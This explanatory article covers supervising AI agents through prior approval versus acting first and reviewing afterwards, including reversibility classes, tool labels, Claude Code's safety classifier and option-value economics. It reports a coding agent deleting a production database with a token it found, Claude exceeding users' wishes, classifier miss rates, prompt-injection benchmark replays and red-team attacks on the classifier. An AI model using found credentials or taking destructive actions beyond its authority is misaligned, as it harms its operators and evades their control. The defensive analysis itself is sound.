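# Letting AI act at once on reversible actions and reviewing afterwards

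## Acting first and reviewing afterwards

An AI agent is an AI system that acts through tools, for example by editing files, making payments or sending messages. People can supervise an agent by prior approval, where a person must agree before an action runs, or by after-the-fact review, where the action runs at once and a person later judges the result and can reverse it. A third strategy combines the two by letting the agent take reversible actions immediately, subject to later review, and requiring prior approval for irreversible ones.

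The ideas behind this strategy are older than AI agents. By 1981, database engineers were separating actions a system can undo from those it cannot, and in the mid-2000s interface designers recommended an undo option instead of warnings. Researchers applied these ideas to language-model agents in 2024.

### Why prior approval breaks down

Agents work faster than people can check them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reported that the median turn in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, lasted about 45 seconds, and the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes. A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops. But in April 2026 a coding agent took only nine seconds to delete the production database of PocketOS, a firm that makes software for car rental companies, and the outage lasted 30 hours. Both figures for the incident come from the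 OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an incident-monitor entry with an AI-generated summary.

If a person must approve every step, the agent can only work while that person is available. Claude Code originally asked by default before every file write and shell command, which Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says prevented users from starting a large task and walking away. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* similarly warns that without timeouts or a fallback, agents stall indefinitely when reviewers are unavailable.

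People who stay at the desk tend to stop reading the permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of them, and its newer *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the rate at 97%. A high rate proves little by itself, because most prompts concern routine commands that a careful reader would approve too. But users turn down 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they do reject some kinds of request.

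Anthropic also paid for an experiment in which a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was arguing for a product that replaces these prompts, and the testers had no code of their own to lose, so developers at work may well refuse more often. The decline over a session fits the habit explanation, although the testers who click fastest may also be the ones who reach 50 prompts. Developers start a quarter of interactive sessions with the permission checks switched off.

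Interface designers knew this problem from confirmation boxes. In *To Confirm is Useless, to Undo Divine* (2005), Platt complained that people click through them on autopilot. Aza Raskin set out the argument more fully in *Never Use a Warning When you Mean Undo*, published in A List Apart in 2007. Someone who has clicked "Okay" countless times no longer experiences the click as a decision, and a louder warning only makes people want to get rid of it sooner. Forcing them to slow down doesn't reliably help either. The game Guild Wars made players type a character's name before deleting it, and Raskin objected that the typing takes up the attention the decision needs. Designers who offer undo instead assume that people will slip and make the slip easy to reverse. Gmail, for example, deletes a message immediately, but offers an undo link and keeps the message in the trash.

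Raskin offered reasoning and examples but no measurements. His users also differ from people who supervise agents, because they make the slip themselves and usually notice it a moment too late. A supervisor doesn't have that immediate awareness of an agent's mistake and has to look for it.

### The GoEx proposal

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GoEx*, applied the argument to language-model agents. Their running example is an assistant that should send an important email to the user's boss and instead sends a sensitive one to the wrong recipient. They contrasted "pre-facto validation", in which a person checks the proposed code or action, with "post-facto validation", in which the person checks the result. To make checking afterwards tolerable, they proposed an undo for each action wherever one exists, such as deleting a Slack message the agent has just sent.

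For actions that can't be undone, their fallback was "damage confinement", in which the user limits in advance what the agent can access, so that the worst outcome is one the user has already accepted. A user might tolerate a pizza going to the wrong address but keep the agent away from their bank account. The implementation was crude. The software looked for the name of a service in the user's request and released only the credentials for that service, so a request about Slack would not give the agent access to a bank account. For email, they suggested letting the agent read messages but not send them. This narrows the agent's permissions, which differs from the later rule that an irreversible action should wait for a person's consent.

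GoEx was a design proposal with open-source software. Patil and colleagues assumed, without testing it, that people catch more mistakes by looking at results than by looking at code. Their reason was that code is notoriously hard to understand, and they admitted that their advocacy was "somewhat philosophical". They wrote that tasting a cake is probably a better way to judge it than checking the recipe, but that checking the process might be preferable for an audit report.

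This approach depends heavily on that assumption. When a program fails, the failure is often obvious, but a customer record with the wrong address looks as normal as one with the right address. The reviewer has to go back to what the customer asked for, so checking afterwards may take nearly as much work as checking before.

Research on rollback, which returns a system to a recorded earlier state, has remained limited since then. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of memory and state in language-model agents, found some rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. Mechanisms that undo effects outside the agent's own system, such as a payment, were even rarer.

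### Which actions a system can undo

The distinction underneath all this comes from databases. Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, described a transaction as a group of actions that must either all take effect or leave no effects behind. He sorted the actions inside it into three kinds:

- Unprotected actions need no undoing, such as work on a temporary file.
- Protected actions are ones the system can undo, and must undo if the transaction fails. Ordinary database operations belong here.
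- Real actions are ones that no system can undo once they have happened. Gray's examples were operations on cash dispensers and airplane wings.

For protected actions, the system logs old and new values, and it undoes a transaction by working back through the log. Gray compared the log to the string that Theseus unwound in the Labyrinth. Theseus could follow the string back to the entrance, but doing so did not undo his killing of the Minotaur.

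The system can't undo real actions, so it records what it intends to do and does it only at the commit, the moment when a change becomes final or visible to others. Gray's design therefore already contained the rule of going ahead with what the system can undo and holding back the rest. After the commit, the only remedy is another transaction, which Gray called a compensating transaction. For example, a company that has underpaid someone makes a second payment.

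An agent's action is reversible if someone with the authority to do so can fully restore the earlier state before outsiders have seen or acted on the change. It is compensable if nobody can erase it but a second action can offset it at a bounded, known cost, as a refund offsets a wrong charge. It is irreversible if it has a consequence that nobody can undo or offset.

These categories don't map exactly onto Gray's. Dispensing banknotes is a real action in his scheme, but the error is compensable when the bank can correct the customer's balance afterwards, as it often can. A wing movement that brings down the aircraft is irreversible. Some scales are finer, such as the five levels Waghmare and Sufi (2026) propose in *Can You Undo It?*, and the choice of category can depend on the details of a single call. More importantly at the outset, they observe that permission to use a tool does not establish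 whether anyone can undo a mistake made with it.

### The timing condition

An undo function is useful only while it still works. The undo window is the time during which someone can still reverse an action, and the detection lag is the time between a mistaken action and someone noticing the mistake. Reversal works only if

detection lag + time needed to undo < undo window.

In the PocketOS deletion, the window for undoing an action was zero. Railway, a cloud hosting company, hosted the database. Abdelwahab explained on Railway's blog that the agent found a long-lived access token on disk and used it to call Railway's programming interface directly. Customers who deleted data through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions through the programming interface were immediate and permanent. PocketOS therefore could not have met the condition, however vigilant it was.

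Railway did recover the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). The company recovered it directly, not through an undo function available to the customer. Railway then announced the same 48-hour window for the programming interface in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026).

If the undo is nearly instant, such a deletion can be reversed as long as someone notices it within 48 hours. That is easy with a live database, because customers complain. A quieter error can go unnoticed for longer than that over an ordinary weekend. If a wrong deletion happens at six on Friday evening and staff discover it at nine on Monday morning, the detection lag is 63 hours.

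The terms also affect each other. Patil and colleagues pointed out that when feedback comes late, a system may have made further changes that build on the error. The time needed to undo therefore tends to grow with the detection lag, because someone has to separate the later changes from the mistaken one. The window can also shrink, for example when a customer acts on a wrong record.

### The rule as practitioners write it

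Suppose a company's agent takes 1,000 actions a day on customer accounts: 660 reads, 240 record edits, 60 refunds and 40 emails to customers. If a person spent thirty seconds approving each action, the approvals would take eight hours and twenty minutes a day.

AWS recommends three tiers instead. Autonomous actions are low-risk and reversible, and simply run. Notify actions carry medium risk and run while an operator learns of them. Approve actions are high-risk or irreversible, and need a person's explicit consent. The guidance places enforcement at a gateway between the agent and its tools, so the limits hold whatever the agent attempts. One plausible way to sort the invented agent's day is this:

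| Action | Per day | If the agent gets one wrong | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a customer record | 660 | The record is unchanged | Autonomous |
| Edit a record | 240 | Staff restore the old value from the log | Autonomous |
| Issue a refund | 60 | The company charges the customer again or absorbs a known loss | Notify |
| Email a customer | 40 | The company can send a correction, but the customer may have read the first message | Approve |

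Forty approvals at thirty seconds each take twenty minutes. Skipping them is worthwhile only if the time saved, minus the time spent on later review, outweighs the harm from mistakes that get through. The notify tier also depends heavily on the timing condition, because a notice helps catch mistakes sooner only if the operator reads it.

Irreversible messages make up 4% of the invented agent's actions, which is an unusually large share. When Anthropic sampled nearly a million tool calls from its customers' agents, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer. Claude itself rated the calls. Nearly half of them came from software engineering, where version control makes many mistakes easy to undo, so a customer-service company should expect a higher share.

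Other designs follow a similar rule. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a system for computer security teams, isolates a suspicious email or cuts off a live session without asking, but needs human authorization to wipe data or destroy a credential. It attaches a script to each proposed action that an analyst can run to reverse the action. *Parallax* (2026) has the system save its state before any destructive step and recommends human approval for irreversible actions that affect outside systems. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that the harder an action is to repair, the more evidence and independent review it should have before it runs.

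Claude Code combines review afterwards with approval in advance. Anthropic lets the agent edit files inside a project without a check, because developers can review those edits through version control. Shell commands and most actions with outside effects first go to a classifier, a second model that can block them. In the experiment with paid testers, the classifier stopped 89% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic still recommends that people check the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

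AWS sorts actions by impact as well as by reversibility, since an edit that is easy to reverse can still do harm before anyone reviews it. Suppose one of the invented agent's 240 edits changes the bank account to which the company sends a customer's refunds. Staff could restore the old account number from the log in seconds, but if the next refund goes out before anyone looks, the money reaches a stranger. That edit therefore belongs in the approve tier with the emails.

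## Sorting actions by how well they can be undone

Waghmare and Sufi classify each call by what someone could restore or offset if it succeeded exactly as requested. A single class for all record edits would be too coarse, because the same tool may change a customer's phone number or the bank account that receives their refunds. The classes run from R0 to R4, and the last column below applies them to the invented company.

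| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested rule | Invented company |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because no outside state changes | Act | 660 reads |
| R1, restorable | Writing back the exact earlier state | Act, then notify | Most of the 240 record edits |
| R2, compensable | A known further action at a bounded cost | Ask, or stay within a pre-approved budget | 60 refunds |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | Edits that only staff can reverse |
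| R4, irreversible | No recovery or compensation exists | Never act alone | 40 emails |

R3 also covers changes to access rights, passwords, physical objects and the availability of a service. A person can still authorize an R4 action.

Letting an agent act first depends mostly on R1, since reads need no undoing. Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for exact restoration:

- A version history, or a copy made before the action, must hold the earlier state in full.
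- Whoever acts must already be able to write that state back without another person's help.
- Nobody outside may have seen, received or acted on the change.

An audit log, the lasting record of what an agent did, may meet the first requirement but neither of the others. Under the second, if the invented agent can edit a record but only staff can restore the old value, the edit belongs in R3 and the agent has to ask every time. The company could fix that by letting the agent restore old values itself. The third requirement is harder to meet through a technical change, because a customer may notice a new address in their online account within minutes.

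When a call has several effects, the one that is hardest to undo decides its class, so a call made to update a record and send the customer a message is R4. Automatic notices that merely accompany a change are an exception and don't affect the class. This exception looks too lenient, because a rollback can't make someone forget reading "your bank details have changed". Waghmare and Sufi concede that a reviewer who counts such notices may assign higher classes.

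An unclassified tool counts as R4. A company can lower an action's class if it documents why, for example because it saves a copy before each edit, but it can never lower the class of a disclosure. Restoring a saved copy doesn't undo payments or automatic processes that the edit set off, so the change of bank account can't be R1.

Refunds are the hardest to place. They belong in R2 only if the company knows what a mistaken refund will cost, and it can have a refund function without knowing that. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), which grades twelve kinds of action, counts updates to customer records as reversible and all movements of funds as irreversible. Under that grading, the invented company would hold 100 actions a day for approval instead of 40. At thirty seconds each, the approvals would take fifty minutes instead of twenty.

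### Labels for 536 tools

Waghmare and Sufi drafted reversibility labels, with AI assistance, for 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard through which agents call tools from different suppliers. They rated 333 of the tools (62.1%) as having no effect and 115 (21.5%) as irreversible. Only 31 were restorable, which is 15% of the 203 tools that change anything. Each label reflects the broadest thing a tool can do, so some tools also have safer uses.

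Sufi then reviewed 150 of the tools with AI help and rated 148. An AI system had proposed the ratings for 139 of those, and he approved them in batches. His ratings matched the registry's for 75 tools, were higher for 67 and lower for six.

The match rate of 51% understates agreement across the registry, because the sample deliberately included every tool in the two small classes R1 and R2. Weighting the results by the registry's actual mix of classes gives about 74%. But Sufi kept only one of the 31 tools labeled restorable in that class, moving 15 to compensable, 10 to hard to recover, and five to irreversible. He left 30 of the 34 irreversible tools in his sample where they were. The two sets of ratings therefore largely agree on which actions to hold back, but hardly at all on which changes an agent may make before review.

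Some of the differences came from assumptions about who could do the recovery and whether outsiders might see the change. Only one coauthor approved the AI's suggestions, so this review can't establish which label is right or how often two independent reviewers would agree.

### What publishers declare about their tools

A company that connects its agent to hundreds of outside tools would rather not classify them by hand. MCP lets publishers attach four yes-or-no hints to a tool, though nothing enforces them. The hints cover whether the tool only reads, whether it can destroy something, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it reaches outside systems.

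Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, collected these hints from 98,291 tools on remote servers in the official MCP registry, without calling any of the tools. They found at least one hint on 74% of tools, but more than half of those tools came from a single publisher, which supplied 45% of the total and filled in all four fields on every one. Only 12.9% of tools carried an applicable risk label, meaning that the publisher had not marked the tool read-only and had stated whether it was destructive. Just 3.1% declared a destructive operation. These last two percentages barely change if the large publisher is left out.

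This doesn't mean that 3.1% of tools are dangerous. More than half were marked read-only, which makes the destructive hint irrelevant, and about a quarter had no hints at all. An honest publisher could also mark an email tool as non-destructive, because sending a message destroys nothing. The census covers only servers that responded, roughly half of the 9,234 that Trofimov and Novikov tried.

Even accurate hints omit information that a reversal rule requires: the undo action, who may use it, what it costs and how long it stays available. When Waghmare and Sufi translated the hints for 481 tools into their own classes, 118 of the results differed from the registry's labels. For 20 tools, a company relying on the hints would have skipped an approval that the labels require, and for 41 it would have sought an approval that they don't require. The registry labeled ten tools irreversible that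 the hints marked read-only. The registry's labels are drafts, so these disagreements can't be counted as errors on either side.

### One tool can belong in several classes

A label attached to a tool's name is the same whether the tool is used on a phone number or a bank account. Waghmare and Sufi instead classify each call by the tool's broadest effect and lower the class only for specific arguments they recognize, such as a request to preview a file edit. They warn against assuming that a database query only reads data because it begins with SELECT, the command for reading, since it can still call a function that changes something. Their software assigned the expected class in all 738 checks, but they had derived the expected classes from the same rules the software uses, so the result only confirms that it follows those rules.

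A tool call's arguments don't always determine whether it can be undone either. Anthropic gives the example of a git push, which uploads code to a shared repository. The upload is routine if the repository belongs to the team and a leak if it is public, so Claude Code now checks the destination first. When Waghmare and Sufi tested recovery after closing a browser tab, some unsaved drafts came back and others were lost, depending on the browser and the text editor. This result counts against *Revisable by Design* (2026), which gives each task a "reversibility ratio" and holds that the task's tools determine the ratio before the task starts.

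What the agent has already read also matters. Suppose the invented agent reads one customer's record and then emails another customer. The read changes nothing and the email may be routine, but together they can disclose the first customer's details to the second. A web request can also leak data, because an agent can put private text into the address it requests. Waghmare and Sufi built a "session guard" for this problem. Once the agent has read data, the guard classes every call that could send data out as R4 unless all the call's destinations are on an approved list.

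Waghmare and Sufi tested the guard by replaying 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model. The runs came from the benchmarks AgentDojo, which plants hostile instructions in material the agent reads, and τ²-bench, which simulates customer service. Attacks had succeeded in 47 runs, and in 29 of those they could tie the success to a particular action. The guard would have asked for approval before all 29 actions, while a simpler rule that asks before every write would have asked before 18 of them. On the 1,209 runs without an attack, the guard would have asked 1,904 times and the simpler rule 1,895 times.

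All 11 additional catches came from a simulated Slack workspace and depended on treating web requests as possible leaks. When Waghmare and Sufi treated those requests as ordinary reads, the count fell back to 18. Nobody answered the prompts, and the replay kept counting calls past the point where a refusal might have changed the rest of the run, so it doesn't estimate how much harm was prevented. It also leaves out the 18 successful attacks that Waghmare and Sufi couldn't tie to an action.

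More disappointingly, the guard produced no fewer prompts than asking before every write. A pre-approved budget for compensable actions would presumably have reduced the number, but the replay didn't include one.

### Searching for an undo before acting

Instead of labeling each tool, a system can look for the undo itself. Some reinforcement-learning researchers train systems to estimate reversibility, whereas Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, use written rules that people can inspect. For each tool that changes data, a person records in advance which other tool reverses it, under what condition and at what loss. When the agent proposes a call, the software works backwards and assembles a candidate sequence of inverse steps. Each step *u* gets a score φ(*u*) between 0 and 1:

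- An exact inverse scores *w*, the rule-writer's confidence in it.
- An inverse that works only under some condition scores *w* if the condition currently holds and 0 otherwise.
- A compensation scores *w* × (1 − loss).
- An action that uses something up for good, or has an effect outside the system, scores 0.

The whole sequence π scores only as well as its weakest step:

φ(π) = min φ(*u*), taken over all steps *u* in π.

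The software refuses the call if it can't find a complete sequence or if the score is below 0.80. For example, a compensation with a confidence of 0.9 and a loss of 0.2 scores 0.72, so the software refuses the call. The software never tests the inverse steps, so a high score is a prediction that recovery would work.

Kang and colleagues tested this on τ²-bench with six models. On airline tasks, average task reward rose by 0.11 to 0.18 for four models but fell by 0.07 and 0.12 for the two strongest. On retail tasks, five of the six did worse, and the reward for gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.455 to 0.213. The retail calls blocked most often were returns and exchanges, which customers can legitimately request. Across all three domains, the method helped in eight of 18 combinations of model and domain.

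The search may contribute little to the airline gains. In a separate test, Kang and colleagues allowed only exact inverses, and since the airline rules contain none, the software refused nearly every change. The main test model still gained 0.087 points, compared with 0.080 using the full search. Each version had its own baseline and the uncertainty ranges overlap, so the test doesn't show whether the full search works better or worse than refusing nearly every change. Task reward also doesn't measure how much harm was prevented.

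*SABER* (2025) suggests why refusing changes might help a weak agent. The study compared three models' runs with successful reference runs and counted the extra or missing steps, separating state-changing steps from read-only ones. Each extra or missing state-changing step cut the odds of success by 55% to 92% on airline tasks and by 87% to 96% on retail tasks. For an agent that would otherwise succeed 80% of the time, a 92% cut in the odds leaves a success rate of about 24%. Extra or missing read-only steps reduced the odds far less, although the paper gives the reduction as below 10% in one place and as 19% for one model in another. State-changing steps made up only 14% to 18% of all steps.

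Some of this gap is almost automatic, because an extra refund changes the outcome and an extra search usually doesn't. The count also misses errors where an agent takes the right number of actions on the wrong records. *SABER* separates changes from reads but doesn't consider whether the changes could be undone. Its finding is a good reason to check changes in general, but it doesn't support letting reversible ones through without a check.

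### Small steps that add up

A score based on the weakest step doesn't depend on the number of steps. If each of 100 undo steps independently worked 99% of the time, the score would be 99%, but the chance that all 100 worked would be only 37%.

The invented company could have this problem with refunds. One mistaken refund of €50 is a small, known loss. If the agent misreads a policy and issues 60 of them a day for 30 days, the loss is €90,000, and the company may never get most of it back. No single refund would look worse than the first. A budget limits this kind of loss because it applies to the total.

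Steps that don't involve money can also combine to cause harm. Trofimov and Novikov describe an agent that works on two branches of a task at once. One branch reserves a room, the other sends out invitations naming it, and the first branch then cancels the reservation. They point out that this would do harm even if the agent could reverse the invitations. Several agents together can also have abilities that none of them has alone, so *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* tests combined actions at the level of the whole system.

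### Letting a model judge each call

The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode evaluates each call in context and treats a chain of commands as one action. Anthropic published its error rates in March 2026. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data and 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. The last figure is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

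These figures reflect a deliberate tradeoff between catching dangerous actions and allowing harmless ones. A fast first stage, tuned to err towards blocking, missed 6.6% of the 52 cases but stopped 8.5% of harmless actions. Anthropic added a slower second stage that rechecks the actions the first one flags, which removed most of the needless blocks but also let more dangerous actions through.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the deletion or overwrite as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorized. For example, it took a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as consent to overwrite the repository's history. Better reversibility labels wouldn't have prevented these errors.

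Anthropic later worked with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which attacked the classifier with synthetic examples. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks were more malicious than Claude's ordinary mistakes, so the 7% doesn't replace the earlier 17%.

### How often agents take irreversible actions

Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of its customers' agent calls are irreversible is far lower than the 21.5% figure for tools in the registry. Both figures can be right, because a registry lists each tool once, however often agents call it. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 MCP tools, found, for example, that software-related tools made up 67% of those published but 90% of use, as measured by downloads.

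The 0.8% estimate also has weaknesses. Anthropic judged each call in isolation, so the estimate would miss the €90,000 of refunds. Because it sampled calls, a coding agent that edits files all day counts for far more than an agent that makes one large payment. It also couldn't reliably separate real actions from tests. The share may also be rising. *How are AI agents used?* reports that tools that change things grew from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. But many such changes are easy to undo, and the paper measures use by downloads, which don't show whether an agent ever called the tool.

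An agent that makes few irreversible calls may still interrupt people often. In Waghmare and Sufi's replay, the session guard would have asked for approval on 22% of the calls in runs without an attack. More than nine-tenths of those runs simulated customer service, and the guard asked before compensable actions as well as irreversible ones. For a company like the invented one, the number of approvals may depend more on how it treats refunds than on how many irreversible actions its agent takes.

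## Deciding when to act and when to wait

A reversibility class describes what recovery would take, but not whether waiting for approval is worthwhile. Economists have studied a similar problem since the 1970s. Their usual example is wild land that a developer can build on today or next year, but can never restore.

### The irreversibility effect

Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry both showed in 1974 that an irreversible choice should meet a higher bar if people will learn more later. OECD guidance on cost-benefit analysis lists three ingredients of this "irreversibility effect": uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn.

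The standard model has two periods. Someone who acts in the first is committed in the second, while someone who waits can still choose either way. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, compares two values of waiting:

- Waiting when one will learn = u₁ + E[max u₂]
- Waiting while ignoring that learning = u₁ + max E[u₂]

Here u₁ is the first-period payoff from waiting, u₂ is the second-period payoff, E is the average over possible outcomes, and max means taking the better of acting and not acting. A person who learns first can pick the better option for each outcome, while a person who ignores the learning has to pick one option for all of them. The quasi-option value is the first person's average payoff minus the second's, and it can't be negative, because extra information never forces anyone into a worse choice.

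Suppose the invented company's agent proposes deleting a batch of old customer records. Deleting them pays €10,000 in the first month. After that it either pays another €40,000 or, if another department turns out to need the records, costs €60,000. The two outcomes are equally likely, and an audit at the end of the month will reveal which one applies. In thousands of euros:

- Deleting now, with no backup, is worth 10 + ½(40) − ½(60) = 0.
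- Waiting for the audit is worth ½(40) + ½(0) = 20, because the company deletes the records only if the news is good.
- Waiting while ignoring the audit is worth 0, because a later deletion would lose 10 on average and the company would never do it.

The quasi-option value is therefore €20,000. An analyst who replaced the uncertain outcome with its average would rate deleting now and never deleting as equally good, and would overlook the entire €20,000.

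If the company keeps a backup and can restore the records at cost *k*, deleting now is worth 10 + ½(40) − ½*k*, or 30 − *k*/2. That beats waiting when *k* is below 20. The €60,000 loss no longer counts, because staff restore the records before it occurs. The company now only has to weigh the €10,000 gained by not waiting against an even chance of paying *k*. If the backup expires before the audit, deleting now is worth 0 again.

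Waiting can have value even when acting looks much better on average. In *Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1989) considered a wild relative of corn from a remote part of Mexico that might help breeders produce a perennial crop. The expected future benefits were $3.111 billion from developing the land and $0.763 billion from preserving it. The option value was still $0.328 billion, so development made sense only if its immediate benefits exceeded those of preservation by more than this amount. They assumed the probabilities for illustration, so these figures don't estimate what the land was worth.

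### Two kinds of option value

Waiting can be the wrong choice even when quasi-option value is positive. In an exchange with the economist Freeman, Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, traced his objections to a confusion between this value, which is never negative, and the net benefit of waiting, which can be negative. They described quasi-option value as a shadow tax on acting now that corrects a decision made without considering later learning. Adding the tax to a decision that already accounts for that learning would count the learning twice.

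Traeger's rule is to act now only if the net present value of acting exceeds the quasi-option value plus a "simple option value", which is the value of being able to act later without having learned anything. The simple option value is zero in the deletion example, because deleting next month without new information would lose money on average.

Investment theory has a similar concept. In their 1994 book on investment under uncertainty, Dixit and Pindyck started with a firm that can build a factory now or wait to see whether prices rise. Their option value is the best the firm can do if it can act now or later, minus the best it can do if it must act now or never. In the table, only the first-month gain from deletion varies, and values are in thousands of euros.

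| First-month gain | Deleting now | Waiting for the audit | Quasi-option value | Dixit-Pindyck value | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 | Wait |
| 25 | 15 | 20 | 20 | 5 | Wait |
| 35 | 25 | 20 | 20 | 0 | Delete now |

The two values match in the first row and differ after that. Fisher (1997) argued in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that they were formally equivalent. His proof subtracts one maximum from another and cancels their common terms. That works when waiting is the better choice in both maxima, but in the second row someone who ignores the audit would delete now, so the terms don't cancel.

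Mensink and Requate (2005) rejected the equivalence in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*. They split the Dixit-Pindyck value into the quasi-option value and a second part, the value of postponing regardless of uncertainty. Traeger generalized the relation. When the net present value of acting now is zero or more,

Dixit-Pindyck value = max(quasi-option value + simple option value − net present value, 0).

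Fisher's critics are right about the algebra, but the dispute has little effect on what anyone should do. Traeger shows that the Dixit-Pindyck value and the quasi-option value lead to the same decision when people use them correctly. The Dixit-Pindyck value gives a simpler rule, which is to wait when it is positive. The quasi-option value is more useful for deciding whether an audit or a second opinion is worth waiting for, because it isolates the value of learning.

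### When the effect weakens or reverses

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, showed that when an irreversible choice is all-or-nothing, such as whether to send an email, the prospect of better information never weakens the case for waiting. The result needs a further condition when the choice is a matter of degree, such as how many of 10,000 emails to send today. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, also notes that some conclusions about option value change for choices of this second kind.

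Epstein's condition concerns *J*(*x*, π), the best result still attainable after a first choice *x*, given the probabilities π that someone holds once the new information is in. He looked at the slope of *J* with respect to *x*:

- If the slope is convex in π, better information raises the best first choice.
- If the slope is concave in π, better information lowers it.
- If the slope is neither, the direction depends on the particular information.

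In one of his examples, a planner can pave farmland but can't turn a highway back into a farm. If *x* is the farmland left intact, the slope is convex, so a planner who expects better information paves less, as the irreversibility effect predicts.

Expecting better information later can also lead people to choose the less flexible option, as with savings. Saving is the flexible choice because money spent today is gone. But someone who expects to invest more wisely later can worry less about the future and spend more now. In Epstein's model, better information raises savings when a person's relative risk aversion is below one and lowers them when it is above one.

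Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, replied that real failures of the effect are unusual. In simulations that varied risk aversion separately from people's reluctance to shift consumption between periods, they traced the savings result to the reluctance, not to risk aversion. They concluded that the effect holds when a decision maker adds up benefits over time. A company that totals its costs in euros does roughly that, so Epstein's exception is probably a minor concern for it.

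A more practical problem is that waiting may be irreversible too. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, examined this problem in climate policy. Emitting less today avoids irreversible environmental damage, but investing less in pollution control avoids unrecoverable spending on equipment that may turn out to be unnecessary. Ulph and Ulph (1997) showed that even the simplest model of global warming meets neither of Epstein's conditions, so his theorem can't determine whether the prospect of learning more is a reason to emit less now or more. They derived another condition under which it is a reason to emit less, which is the irreversibility effect.

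The invented company faces the same tension if the old records could leak while it waits for the audit. If that risk adds an expected permanent loss of €25,000, waiting has an expected value of −€5,000, and deleting now is better even without a backup. A security agent that waits for permission to cut off an intruder runs a similar risk.

The argument also changes when people can learn only by acting. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) call this "dependent learning". An oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether a site holds oil in commercial quantities, whereas biologists can study a wild plant without anyone building on its habitat. Dependent learning strengthens the case for some action, but the right amount depends on how quickly the information arrives.

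If no audit is possible in the deletion example, the only way to find out who needs the records may be to delete some and see who complains. Deleting everything is then worth 0, and so is waiting. But if deleting a tenth of the records reveals the answer, and gains and losses are proportional to the number deleted, a trial is worth 1 + ½(40) − ½(6) = 18, nearly as much as the audit.

### The cost comparison for one action

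In the two-period model, waiting reveals the truth. Waiting for a person's approval often doesn't, because the approver may miss the error, and a later reviewer may miss it too. A comparison of expected costs can allow for both. It needs seven inputs:

- *p* is the chance that the action is an error.
- *L* is the loss if nobody corrects it.
- *q* is the chance that someone catches the error in time to reverse it.
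- *s* is the share of the loss that a reversal undoes.
- *u* is the cost of carrying out the reversal.
- *w* is the cost of waiting for approval, including the approver's time.
- *m* is the share of errors the approver misses.

If the agent acts first and someone catches the error in time, the company pays *u* and still loses *L*(1 − *s*). If nobody does, it loses all of *L*. The expected cost of acting first is therefore

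*p*[*q*(*L*(1 − *s*) + *u*) + (1 − *q*)*L*] = *p*[*L*(1 − *qs*) + *qu*].

If the action waits, the company pays *w* every time and loses *L* whenever the approver misses an error. It should let the agent act first if

*p*[*L*(1 − *qs*) + *qu*] < *w* + *pmL*.

When approvers and reviewers catch everything and reversal is complete, the rule reduces to *pu* < *w*. In the deletion with a backup, *p* is ½, *u* is *k* and *w* is the €10,000 lost by waiting, so the threshold for *k* is again €20,000. When reversal is impossible, both *s* and *u* are zero, and the rule becomes *p*(1 − *m*)*L* < *w*. The agent should then act first only if the approver's time and the delay cost more than the losses the approver would prevent.

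Here are two cases from the invented company, with invented inputs:

| | Refund | Email that may disclose a file |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of error, *p* | 1% | 0.1% |
| Loss, *L* | €200 | €50,000 |
| Chance of catching it in time, *q* | 0.8 | Makes no difference |
| Share undone, *s* | 0.9 | 0 |
| Cost of undoing, *u* | €5 | €0 |
| Share the approver misses, *m* | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Cost of waiting, *w* | €0.50 | €0.50 |
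| **Expected cost of acting first** | **€0.60** | **€50.00** |
| **Expected cost of holding** | **€1.10** | **€15.50** |

The agent should issue the refund and hold the email, but the second decision matters much more. Letting 60 refunds a day through saves €30, while letting 40 such emails a day through would cost an extra €1,380. Even with approval, the emails have an expected cost of €620 a day, nearly all of it from disclosures that the approver misses. The company would gain more by making those approvals more accurate than by making them faster.

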